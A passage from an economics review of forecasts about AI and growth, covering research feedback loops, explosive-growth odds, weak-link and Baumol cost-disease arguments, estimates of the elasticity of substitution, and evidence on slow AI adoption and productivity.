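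Much of the argument depends on that "if". The estimates come from years in which the number of researchers, the supply of chips and the amount of money all rose together, so it's hard to tell how much of the progress came from the researchers. Automation would increase research effort by a large factor, while the supply of chips for running experiments might not keep pace, and the return to research has not yet been measured under those conditions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper on AI that improves AI, includes among its open problems measuring the return to research when the economy is not growing steadily and estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with economic feedback in the model.

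The philosopher Toby Ord argues in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that growth towards a singularity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Growth can be faster than exponential without ever approaching infinity at a fixed date. Ord also points out that each cycle of the feedback loop takes time. If developers need a year to train and test each new model, for example, even a very strong loop completes only one cycle a year.

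The 2026 scenarios from Korinek and colleagues seem to contradict this. In them, AI's effect on research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, where GDP ends up 32 percent higher than without AI. Korinek is also one of Davidson's co-authors, so the difference between their results is unlikely to come from rival schools of thought.

The number is small because the scenarios assume that society spends a given share of GDP on research, so AI increases research only by increasing GDP. A 5 percent larger research budget raises productivity growth from 1.00 to at most 1.05 percent a year. In the extreme scenario, the budget rises by about a third. That would eventually increase the stock of ideas by 10 percent, but most of the increase takes decades, and by 2030 the stock is only 0.6 percent higher.

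Korinek and colleagues call their estimate "likely a lower bound" because their model leaves out some important feedback between research and automation. The model assumes that AI's abilities follow a preset path, so it excludes the loop that drives Davidson's result, in which discoveries produce better AI. Their finding is good evidence that a richer economy with a bigger research budget will not transform growth by 2030, but it provides little evidence about AI that improves itself.

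### Erdil and Besiroglu's odds

Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that even a level effect from automation could be large enough to make growth explosive for a time. They regard this argument as weaker than the AK argument and the research loop.

They then go through nine objections and judge how likely each is to prevent explosive growth, using words that stand for ranges of probability.

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
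|---|---|
| Regulation restricts AI | 10 to 33% |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | 10 to 33% |
| Automation proceeds slowly | 10 to 33% |
| Developers can't make AI reliably do what people intend | 10 to 33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10 to 33% |
| Research is harder than expected | 1 to 10% |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | 1 to 10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1 to 10% |
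| Physical laws limit output | 1 to 10% |

They accept that slow automation could prevent explosive growth. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, for example, it would grow by about 12 percent a year. But they think full automation would come at most 30 to 40 years after AI's first large economic effects, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly. They also expect automating the last tasks to bring the largest gains, since it would remove the final bottlenecks.

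They consider explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" (a 33 to 66 percent chance) if AI that can do most or all of the economy's tasks arrives in that time. They call any estimate under 20 percent unreasonably low. They report that Davidson gave 30 percent in 2021, under a similar condition.

The overall figure is higher than the table alone would suggest. If each of the five stronger objections had a 20 percent chance of blocking explosive growth, each of the four weaker ones had a 5 percent chance, and all nine were independent, the chance that none of them blocked it would be only 27 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate is higher because they think the objections are correlated. If very capable AI can find a way around one bottleneck, it can probably find ways around others, and if it can't, several objections may hold at once.

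This is a reasonable point, but it makes the estimate depend on how much practical power extra intelligence brings, which the review lists as an open question. The ranges are also judgements with no track record. The review's most useful result may be its narrower finding that confident forecasts in either direction are hard to defend once we assume full automation.

### Models of the path to full automation

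An AK model describes the economy only after machines have taken over all the work. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the years before, when machines can do some tasks and investors must decide how much to spend on automating the rest. The name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, where "endogenous" means that the model calculates investment and automation instead of taking them as given.

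GATE has three linked parts. The first turns spending on chips, data centres and research into effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The second turns effective compute into automation. More compute for training lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and more compute for running it lets it do more work on each task. The third combines AI, human workers and capital to produce output, part of which is reinvested in AI. The earlier example fixed saving at 20 percent, but in GATE an imaginary planner chooses how much to save to give people the most valuable consumption over time, so investment rises early when AI is expected to bring high returns.

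The output is a set of year-by-year paths for GDP, consumption, investment, computing and the share of tasks automated. These are scenarios based on assumptions that users choose, including how much computing full automation requires and how well AI's work substitutes for human work. Growth can accelerate because higher economic output allows more investment in AI, which raises output further. The extra cost of building capital quickly can slow this growth, as can energy limits on computing and, if users add one, an input that nobody can produce, such as land.

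Epoch AI lists many omissions from GATE, which bias its growth forecasts in different directions. The model leaves out productivity gains from research outside AI, which makes its forecasts too low if AI speeds up science in general. Other omissions probably make them too high. GATE ignores shortages of training data and doesn't distinguish manual from mental tasks, so it treats physical work as no harder to automate than office work. Its basic version also assumes a planner who knows the future and faces none of the conflicts of real markets, though an optional setting adds uncertainty about how much computing automation needs. GATE is more useful for finding out which assumptions produce explosive growth than for judging whether it will happen.

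Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) focuses on one of those assumptions, the difficulty of the hardest tasks. They rank human tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do increasingly complex ones over time. If there is no upper limit to complexity, people always have some work that machines can't yet do. If there is a limit, machines can eventually do every task. Output then grows with capital, as in the AK model, and wages collapse because machines compete for every job.

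*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) summarises two scenarios in which there is a limit to how difficult human work can be. Machines reach full automation within 20 years in the baseline scenario and within five in the aggressive one. These dates are assumptions, so the scenarios show what would follow from full automation but give no evidence about when to expect it. They also show that two economists could agree on every feature of today's AI and still forecast opposite futures because they disagree about whether that limit exists.

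### What people in the AI industry expect

Dario Amodei's forecast of 10 to 15 percent annual growth falls well short of explosive growth, though it would make an economy four to eight times as large after 15 years. China is a partial precedent. Erdil and Besiroglu note that it sustained growth of around 10 percent a year while catching up with richer countries, and reached about 15 percent in its fastest year. But China could copy technology that already existed elsewhere.

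In Erdil and Besiroglu's AK model, with 20 percent saving and no depreciation, growth of 10 to 15 percent corresponds to a machine worker that costs about $40,000 to $70,000. Amodei's range could therefore describe either full automation with fairly expensive machines or partial automation with cheap ones.

Others in the industry suggest higher growth rates. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, has suggested 30 percent or more, which matches the $15,000 example. Sholto Douglas predicts that the economy will double every year in the 2030s. In the same model, a machine worker would have to cost less than $3,000 for that to happen, so his prediction depends on much cheaper chips, a strong research loop or far more saving. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* discusses a policy proposal called Plan A that includes growth of 50 percent in 2032.

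Not everyone close to the technology accepts such numbers. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts both Plan A's growth figure and the rapid spread of AI it assumes. Amodei and Douglas know more than most economists about what the next models will be able to do, but they work for a company whose value depends on those models. Their knowledge is also more useful for predicting how soon machines could do the work than for estimating saving rates, depreciation and the returns to research, which determine how fast the economy would grow afterwards.

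## The case that tasks left to people will hold growth back

If machines do nearly every task, the tasks left to people may become weak links, and growth prospects can be very different from those under full automation.

The idea predates modern AI. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published a model of development called "O-ring", after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Its lesson, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), is that the most fragile or hardest-to-replace part limits the speed of a complicated process. In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to AI. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their model, machines take over more and more tasks, but growth is still limited by whatever is hard to improve. They allowed for explosive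 growth only if AI took over all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

Jones and Tonetti quantify the argument using US data. Their paper is a draft, and its figures have changed between versions. The figures here are from Version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026.

### The value of infinite productivity

Suppose AI takes over tasks with a cost share of s. Output of those tasks rises to a times its starting level, and output of all other tasks to h times. The formula behind the law firm example then gives total output as a multiple of its starting level:

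Y = [s × a^(−k) + (1 − s) × h^(−k)]^(−1/k), where k = (1 − σ)/σ

If σ is below 1, k is positive, so a^(−k) shrinks towards zero as a grows. With infinitely productive machines the first term vanishes. If nothing else in the economy changes, h is 1 and what remains is:

Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

For the law firm, where s is one half and σ is 0.5, this gives the doubling found earlier.

Jones and Tonetti work through two cases. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2 percent. In the second case, AI does all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer. Workers receive about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one third. They set σ at 0.3:

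(1/(1 − 1/3))^(0.3/0.7) = 1.5^0.43 ≈ 1.19

They report a gain of 18 percent, though the exact figure is closer to 19. The table shows both cases for other values of σ.

| σ | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 0.9 | 20% | about 3,700% |

Jones tells audiences that an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by that task's share of GDP. This holds only when the share is small and σ is near 0.5. The published version of his essay also gives a 19 percent gain from automating cognitive work, but there cognitive work makes up half of the economy's inputs instead of a third, according to Conversable Economist. With that larger share, the formula gives 19 percent if σ is 0.2. If σ is 0.3, automating half of all inputs would raise output by 35 percent.

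A gain of 19 percent is nearly thirty times Acemoglu's ten-year estimate. Spread over a decade, it would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth. The weak-link argument therefore implies a limit on how much partial automation can raise growth, but that limit can be well above the low forecasts for this decade.

### When workers and investment move to the remaining tasks

The 19 percent figure assumes that half the workforce, measured by pay, stops contributing to output. Some of these people would presumably find other work, and investors would put money where it was scarce, both of which would raise h.

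In the cognitive case, manual work and capital each account for a third of the economy's spending. If every displaced worker moved to manual work and did it as well as existing manual workers, the amount of manual work would double. The same formula, with manual work and capital as separate inputs, gives these results.

| What adjusts | Output compared with today |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 times |
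| Capital grows in line with output | 1.35 times |
| All displaced workers move to manual work | 1.5 times |
| Both | 2.7 times |

So the ceiling depends at least as much on these adjustments as on the machines. The last row is optimistic, since a 50-year-old accountant will not quickly become an electrician, and building up the capital would take years. But the first row is too pessimistic except in the very short run. Jones and Tonetti offer it as a warm-up exercise, and in their full model firms move people to the tasks that machines can't do.

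The formula also assumes that the value of automating one task doesn't depend on the other tasks, except through the limits they place on output. The economist Philip Trammell, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), expects machines to learn across tasks, as a worker does on the job. If he is right, automating the second half of a job would bring a much larger gain than automating the first half, and small early gains would be a poor guide to later ones.

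### Baumol's cost disease

If tasks are weak links, spending should shift towards those that improve slowly, as it did in the law firm example. Economists call this shift Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes as it did two centuries ago. But musicians' pay has risen, because otherwise they would take jobs in industries where productivity has grown, so concerts have become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

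Cost disease shrinks the fastest-growing tasks' share of spending, so they add less to the growth of the whole economy. Suppose a third of spending initially goes to tasks whose output grows by 20 percent a year, the output of all other tasks grows by 1 percent a year, and σ is 0.5. Total output grows by 6.6 percent in the first year, but by only 2.3 percent in the eleventh and 1.3 percent in the twenty-first, even though the output of the fast-growing tasks still rises by 20 percent a year.

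Computing provides the best recent evidence that tasks left to people hold growth back. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of US business income paid to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. Companies use far more computing than they did in 2000 but spend a smaller share of their income on it. Jones attributes this to the tasks that people still have to do, such as deciding which matrix a computer should invert, even though the computer can do the inversion very quickly.

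Farming followed the same path, shrinking from most of the economy in many pre-industrial societies to 1 or 2 percent of US GDP. But Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* points to British textiles as a counterexample. Powered looms and spinning machines made cloth much cheaper during the Industrial Revolution, yet the industry's share of the British economy grew, partly because Britain could sell its cloth abroad. The world as a whole can't export its surplus, so farming seems the better guide to global automation. A single country that leads in AI could still export what its automated industries produce, and their share of its economy could grow.

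### What automation contributed to US growth since 1950

Jones and Tonetti's main evidence is an account of past US growth. In their model, either a machine or a person can do a given task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. A firm switches to a machine at the moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do. This gives:

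TFP growth = improvement common to all tasks + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people improve at theirs. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, in percent a year, Jones and Tonetti find:

1.2 ≈ −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6

Nobody can observe the two terms on the right directly, so Jones and Tonetti infer them. Output per worker, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year. Automation can explain such growth even if people get no better at any task, because people who no longer do one task can concentrate on the others. In the model, automating 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year raises this measure by 1.7/(1 − σ), or 2.4 percent a year with σ at 0.3. That accounts for all of the growth, so people's own improvement comes out at about zero, excluding gains from better education,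 which the official statistics have already removed. Jones and Tonetti think this plausible because they doubt that a graduate today, without a computer, is much better at writing essays than a graduate was in 1950.

The calculation requires a history of which tasks machines took over and when, which no statistical agency keeps. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to compile one, but instead used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports. They asked it to list 100 or more essential tasks in each sector, limited to tasks that existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. They then asked it to estimate how far machines had taken over each task at ten-year intervals. With all tasks weighted equally, the average level of automation rises from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023.

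Capital received only 42 percent of income in 2023, although by this count machines did four-fifths of the tasks. People earned the other 58 percent for doing the remaining fifth, as one would expect if those tasks were weak links that limit total output.

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950. In this scenario, machines improve at their historical rate but can do only the tasks they did in 1950. Those tasks become so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero, and further improvement adds almost nothing. At least 87 percent of TFP growth disappears. In their account, growth came much more from giving machines new tasks than from making them better at old ones.

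The result is less secure than the figure of 87 percent suggests. The table gives Jones and Tonetti's own robustness checks for private business.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement common to all tasks, % a year (at most) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Machines' lead, points a year (at least) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 (at least) | 57% | 87% | 134% | not reported |

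With σ at 0.5, productivity would have fallen if automation had been frozen, and people and everything else would have become 0.9 percent less productive each year. That is hard to believe, so either σ is lower or Deep Research overstated the pace of automation. The last column matters more because it shows that if automation ran at half the estimated pace, the machines' lead could be as small as 0.1 points. The method could then no longer show that automation contributed much. The central finding therefore depends on the pace estimated from a chatbot's dates being less than twice the true pace.

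There is some reason to suspect that these estimates overstate the pace of automation. The task lists include only work that already existed in 1950, so they omit newer jobs that people still do, such as managing a website. Jones and Tonetti would reply that these jobs are new ways of doing old tasks, which is how their model treats them. In their January draft, they called the use of ChatGPT the weak link in their results. That draft put the machines' lead at 5 points or more and found that freezing automation would have eliminated essentially all TFP growth. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of a seminar Jones and Tonetti gave in February, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the Deep Research exercise many times to find out how much its answers vary.

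They also use this history to simulate the coming decades, and growth accelerates slowly in the simulations. The results depend on the same uncertain dates and the same assumption that σ is 0.3.

### How economists estimate σ

Economists usually estimate an elasticity of substitution by observing how firms respond when prices change. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 3 percent more machinery per worker, the elasticity between capital and labour is about 0.3. If they use 20 percent more, it is about 2.

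Most such estimates for capital and labour are below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2022 literature review by Gechert and colleagues, who favour 0.3, and studies by Oberfield and Raval (2021), who find 0.5 to 0.7, and Young (2025), who finds 0.4 to 0.5. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. When wages rise, a firm can give more tasks to machines as well as change how much of each task it does, so it can substitute capital for labour more easily than one task for another. This is a good argument for a value below 0.7, but not for 0.3 in particular.

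People who expect faster growth often accept a σ below 1 too. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), models of AI-driven growth generally use values between 0.5 and 0.67, and Epoch AI's GATE uses 0.61. If workers and capital stayed fixed, infinite cognitive work would raise output by 89 percent at σ = 0.61, compared with 19 percent at σ = 0.3. Much of the disagreement about partial automation is therefore about where σ lies between 0.3 and about 0.7, which the data don't settle.

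The data also don't cover AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) observes that Oberfield and Raval's estimates concern traditional capital such as factory equipment. A machine tool helps a machinist, while an AI agent may do the machinist's paperwork, order the parts and plan the week. The estimates are therefore of little use in predicting how firms would combine people with AI agents.

For AI research, the measured elasticity depends heavily on how the inputs are defined. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI companies can replace computing power with researchers' work. When the paper counts all research computing, σ is 2.6, so extra researchers can easily make up for scarce chips. But σ is about zero if the paper instead counts how many experiments a company can run at the scale of its best models, which means extra researchers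 are useless without more chips. The second measure seems closer to how leading companies work, since many ideas need testing at full scale, but choosing between the two is a matter of judgement.

### Epoch AI's estimate for remote work

In 2025 Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI asked almost the same question as Jones and Tonetti and got a far larger estimate. Barnett had the AI model GPT-4o sort the tasks in O*NET by whether a person could do them remotely, and it classified about 34 percent as remote. Barnett then calculated that if AI increased the supply of remote workers by a factor of 100 to 1,000, US GDP would roughly double in the pessimistic case and grow more than tenfold in the optimistic one. Barnett thinks the optimistic case is more likely.

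The share of work automated is almost the same as Jones and Tonetti's one third. Changing the other assumptions one at a time shows which of them cause the gap.

| Assumptions, with 34% of work automated | Output compared with today |
|---|---|
| σ = 0.3, displaced workers stay idle | 1.2 times |
| σ = 0.5, displaced workers stay idle | 1.5 times |
| σ = 0.5, half of displaced workers move to other tasks | 1.9 times |
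| σ = 10, half move, 1,000 times as many remote workers | about 300 times |

Barnett's pessimistic case is thus a weak-link model with a somewhat higher σ and a more realistic labour market. It also leaves out capital, which in effect assumes that buildings and equipment keep pace with output. The 34 percent figure weights all tasks equally, but remote work pays better than average. An earlier study by Dingel and Neiman classified whole jobs and found that the ones people could do from home made up 37 percent of jobs but 46 percent of wages. Using 46 percent would raise the figure in the second row from 1.5 to 1.9 times.

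Any gain beyond roughly a doubling comes from setting σ above 1. Barnett's first argument for doing so is that when about a third of American workers switched to working from home during the pandemic, GDP fell by only about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Fitting the model to US data from 2008 onwards gives a σ of about 13, which Barnett says to take with "a huge grain of salt".

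The pandemic is weak evidence about how well remote tasks can substitute for in-person ones. A lawyer who drafts contracts at home is doing the same task in a different place, which doesn't show whether more contracts can make up for fewer plumbers. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* adds that the tasks that moved online were the ones best suited to it, and that government spending propped up output. Barnett acknowledges that the data could also mean that remote and in-person tasks are hard to substitute for each other, but that far more than a third of work can be done remotely. In that case, the gain from automation would also be large, but it would have a ceiling.

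Barnett's second argument is better. A review of 682 published estimates puts the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers mostly between 1 and 3, and perhaps near 4 after correcting for unpublished studies. But these estimates are for people, who can change tasks. A graduate can wait tables if restaurants are short of staff. Software that does only remote work can't, so the elasticity between it and in-person workers is probably lower than the elasticity between graduates and waiters.

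### Whether σ holds for very large changes

Every estimate of σ comes from modest changes in prices or quantities, while the forecasts apply it to a thousandfold or infinite increase. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* gives an example in which this extrapolation greatly overstates growth. In an economy with two firms, an accounting firm relies mostly on remote work and a bricklaying firm relies mostly on in-person work. Customers switch easily between the firms' products, so when remote work becomes cheap, accounting expands and the measured σ is above 10. But neither firm can replace one kind of work with the other. Once accounting has drawn in most of the in-person workers, its own need for them limits output to about 2.3 times its starting level. With a constant σ of 10, output would have risen about 300-fold.

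A σ measured over a few years may instead be too low for a forecast that runs to 2060, because elasticities tend to rise as firms have time to redesign products and retrain staff. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) cites a study of Indian factories by Peter and Ruane in which the elasticity between broad types of materials is well above 1 in the long run but much lower in the short run. That study measures substitution between materials rather than tasks, and the switch from people to machines in Jones and Tonetti's model already captures some, though not all, of this long-run flexibility.

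Engineers can also target the weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that in Jones and Tonetti's model new ideas improve machines by the same proportion at every task, whereas companies have strong reasons to work on whatever is holding them back. As the cost disease raises the share of spending that goes to tasks left to people, the reward for automating those tasks grows too. Coey also suggests that people and AI may do bottleneck tasks together, so that better machines make the remaining workers more productive. For example, an electrician who finds a fault in half the time with an AI model's help eases a bottleneck even though the job has not been automated.

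## The case that slow adoption will hold growth back

An AI system that can do a task adds nothing to output until somebody uses it for that task. To use it well, a firm has to reorganise work, retrain staff, put its data in order and learn when to trust the results. Firms took decades to make such changes for earlier technologies of similar reach. If AI takes as long, its gains will reach the economy gradually, however capable the models become. Someone who rejects the idea of permanent weak links could still accept this argument, because it holds even if AI can eventually do every task.

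### Narayanan, Kapoor and Cowen

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy, but "on the timescale of decades". By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They describe four stages: researchers invent a method, such as the language model; companies turn it into products; people and firms decide to use them; and use spreads as organisations, habits and laws adjust. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, so faster invention does little to speed up the others.

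In a companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that their forecast doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. They point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising are now obvious. They add that earlier software has already sped up many of the steps AI is good at, so the steps that are still slow tend to be limited by regulation or some other outside constraint. This last point is a weak-link argument, and such constraints would limit the size of the gain as well as its speed.

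In November 2026, after newer models had come out, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still held in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that "the speed of human and organizational change" limits the pace of transformation more than AI's abilities do.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, is also optimistic about the models, but in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) he guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. Much of GDP comes from government and the sectors it subsidises, which he expects to adopt AI late and use it badly. He also thinks people will waste much of a better model's ability, because they often can't tell how much better it is. He argues in *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) that the stronger AI gets, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you".

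### How long earlier technologies took

Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. In 1900, according to the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity grew rapidly over the next decade.

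Most factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the central drive shaft. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work, often in a new single-storey building. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) likewise attributes the gains to redesigned factories as well as to the new source of power.

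Computers were also slow to raise productivity. The first commercial microprocessor went on sale in 1971, but in 1987 Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The American productivity boom began only around 1995.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, a number often cited by people who expect slow growth from AI. That average includes poor countries as well as rich ones, and it measures how late a technology arrives in a country, not how long firms there take to make full use of it. Comin and Hobijn also found that newer technologies arrived faster. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up with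 rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. Early access is therefore a poor predictor of heavy use, which matters for AI because almost anyone can open it on a phone.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a firm can lower its productivity before raising it. Suppose a firm of 100 people takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign its work around AI. Output falls by 10 percent, and so does measured productivity, because the statistics don't count the redesign as output. The next year all 100 are back in production, and the new methods let them produce 20 percent more than at the start. Measured productivity rises by a third, from 90 to 120 percent of its starting level. The figures therefore understate what the firm achieved in the first year and overstate it in the second.

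Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve. In 2021 they estimated that US TFP at the end of 2017 would be about 16 percent above the official level if the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software were counted.

There is also evidence of the dip within firms. Barr cites research in which manufacturers lost productivity after adopting a new technology, and those that got through the losses made larger gains later. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, a study of AI in US factories, finds this J-curve, with the early losses concentrated among older businesses.

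People can use the J-curve to excuse almost any disappointing productivity figure today, because productivity would be flat both if firms were investing heavily in reorganisation and if AI did very little. One way to tell these cases apart is to look for the investment. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". A J-curve may still be under way, since time spent on retraining and redesign is harder to observe, but shallow use is weak evidence of one on the scale of electrification.

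### What a delay does to the growth rate

Suppose AI would multiply output by five once the whole economy had put it to full use. How fast the economy grows on the way depends only on how long that takes:

growth rate = 5^(1/years) − 1

| Years to reach five times the output | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 17.5% |
| 20 | 8.4% |
| 30 | 5.5% |
| 40 | 4.1% |

An economy that takes thirty years to become five times as rich ends up in the same place as one that takes ten, but after the first decade it is only 1.7 times as rich as at the start. Growth would count as explosive only if the whole fivefold gain arrived within about six years.

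The table also shows that slow adoption alone can't explain Cowen's forecast of an extra half a percentage point of growth a year. Even if a fivefold gain took 30 years, growth would be more than double the historical 2 percent. At Cowen's rate, a fivefold gain would take over 300 years. An extra half point for 40 years, the longest lag he mentions for electricity, raises output by only 22 percent, which is close to what Jones and Tonetti calculate for infinite cognitive work. His forecast therefore depends on the eventual gain being small as well as slow, and he does cite weak links and cost disease alongside adoption lags.

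We need to know how much of the economy's work people do with AI to tell which path it is on. If each extra percentage point of work done with AI raises output by the same proportion, that share must rise by 10 points a year on the ten-year path and about 3.3 points a year on the thirty-year path.

### Firms that use AI and work done with it

Most published figures on AI adoption give the share of firms that use it. The Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. The Bureau then widened the question from "producing goods or services" to any business function, and the share rose to about 18 percent. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026) follows the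 new series into October 2026, and Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, breaks it down by firm size. Later figures may not be comparable because, under an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence" since 19 October. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weight the answers by employment.

Other measures of adoption use payment records or surveys. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports how many businesses pay for AI among those in the transaction data of Ramp, a payments company. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figures with surveys of workers and executives. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveys nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about their firms and their own working week.

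| What the figure counts | Date | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any business function | Early October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| The same, firms with 250 or more employees | To October 2026 | 41% | Willison |
| The same, all firms weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | Bonney and colleagues |
| US businesses in Ramp's data that pay for AI | September 2026 | 56% | Benaich |
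| US workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| US workers who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| US workers who use it for work every day | November 2025 | 12% | Allen |
| Executives' own use, four countries | November 2025 to January 2026 | 1.5 hours a week | Yotzov and colleagues |

The Ramp figure covers only businesses in Ramp's own sample, which may not resemble other businesses. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) nonetheless introduces it as more than half of all businesses.

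Allen attributes much of the gap between the Census figure, 18 percent at the time, and the executives' 78 percent to how the surveys treat large firms, which employ most people and use AI most. But when Bonney and colleagues weight the Census answers by employment, the figure rises to 32 percent, which closes only about a quarter of the gap. The rest presumably comes from how each survey words its question and who answers it. Allen notes that senior executives may now feel pressure to report using AI, and that Census respondents may read the question as asking about substantial use.

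The firm counts don't measure how much work AI does. In the study by Bonney and colleagues, more than half of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66 percent use it only to help people with tasks. The executives' 1.5 hours are about 4 percent of a 40-hour week. Executives are not typical workers, and time spent with AI is an imperfect measure of work done with it. But if the figure for the whole economy were also near 4 percent, a firm-level adoption rate of 25 or 78 percent would greatly overstate how far automation has progressed.

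Narayanan and Kapoor make the same complaint about popular statistics with the phrase "deployment is not diffusion". For example, a survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors use AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes as use. In 2024, 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent in 2023.

### What has reached the productivity figures

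Utilisation-adjusted total factor productivity, which corrects for how intensively firms use workers and machines, grew by only 0.07 percent over the four quarters to early 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). Output per worker has grown faster, but partly for reasons unrelated to AI. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites tighter immigration policy, which raises the average by leaving fewer people in low-productivity work such as farming and construction.

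In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89 percent of executives also saw no effect of AI on their firm's labour productivity over the past three years. Baslandze and colleagues found positive effects, but the gains executives perceived were larger than the measured ones.

These results are about what such light use would produce. Suppose every worker used AI for 1.5 hours a week and it cut the labour needed for that work by 27 percent, Acemoglu's figure. The same work would otherwise have taken a little over two hours, so each person would save about 33 minutes a week, or 1.4 percent of working time. Over the roughly three years since ChatGPT appeared, that would add less than half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, even on the generous assumption that all the saved time went into output. So the weak productivity figures don't show that AI fails to help where people use it.

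The executives expect AI to raise productivity by another 1.4 percent over three years, and those in the United States expect 2.25 percent, or about three-quarters of a point a year. That would be well above Acemoglu's estimate and well below anything Amodei or Aschenbrenner envisions. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually, and they expect that most of the labour market transition is still to come.

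### Whether AI will spread faster than electricity did

AI doesn't require the rewiring of factories and homes that slowed the spread of electricity. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model on the day it is released. Cowen expects AI to spread faster than electricity did, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

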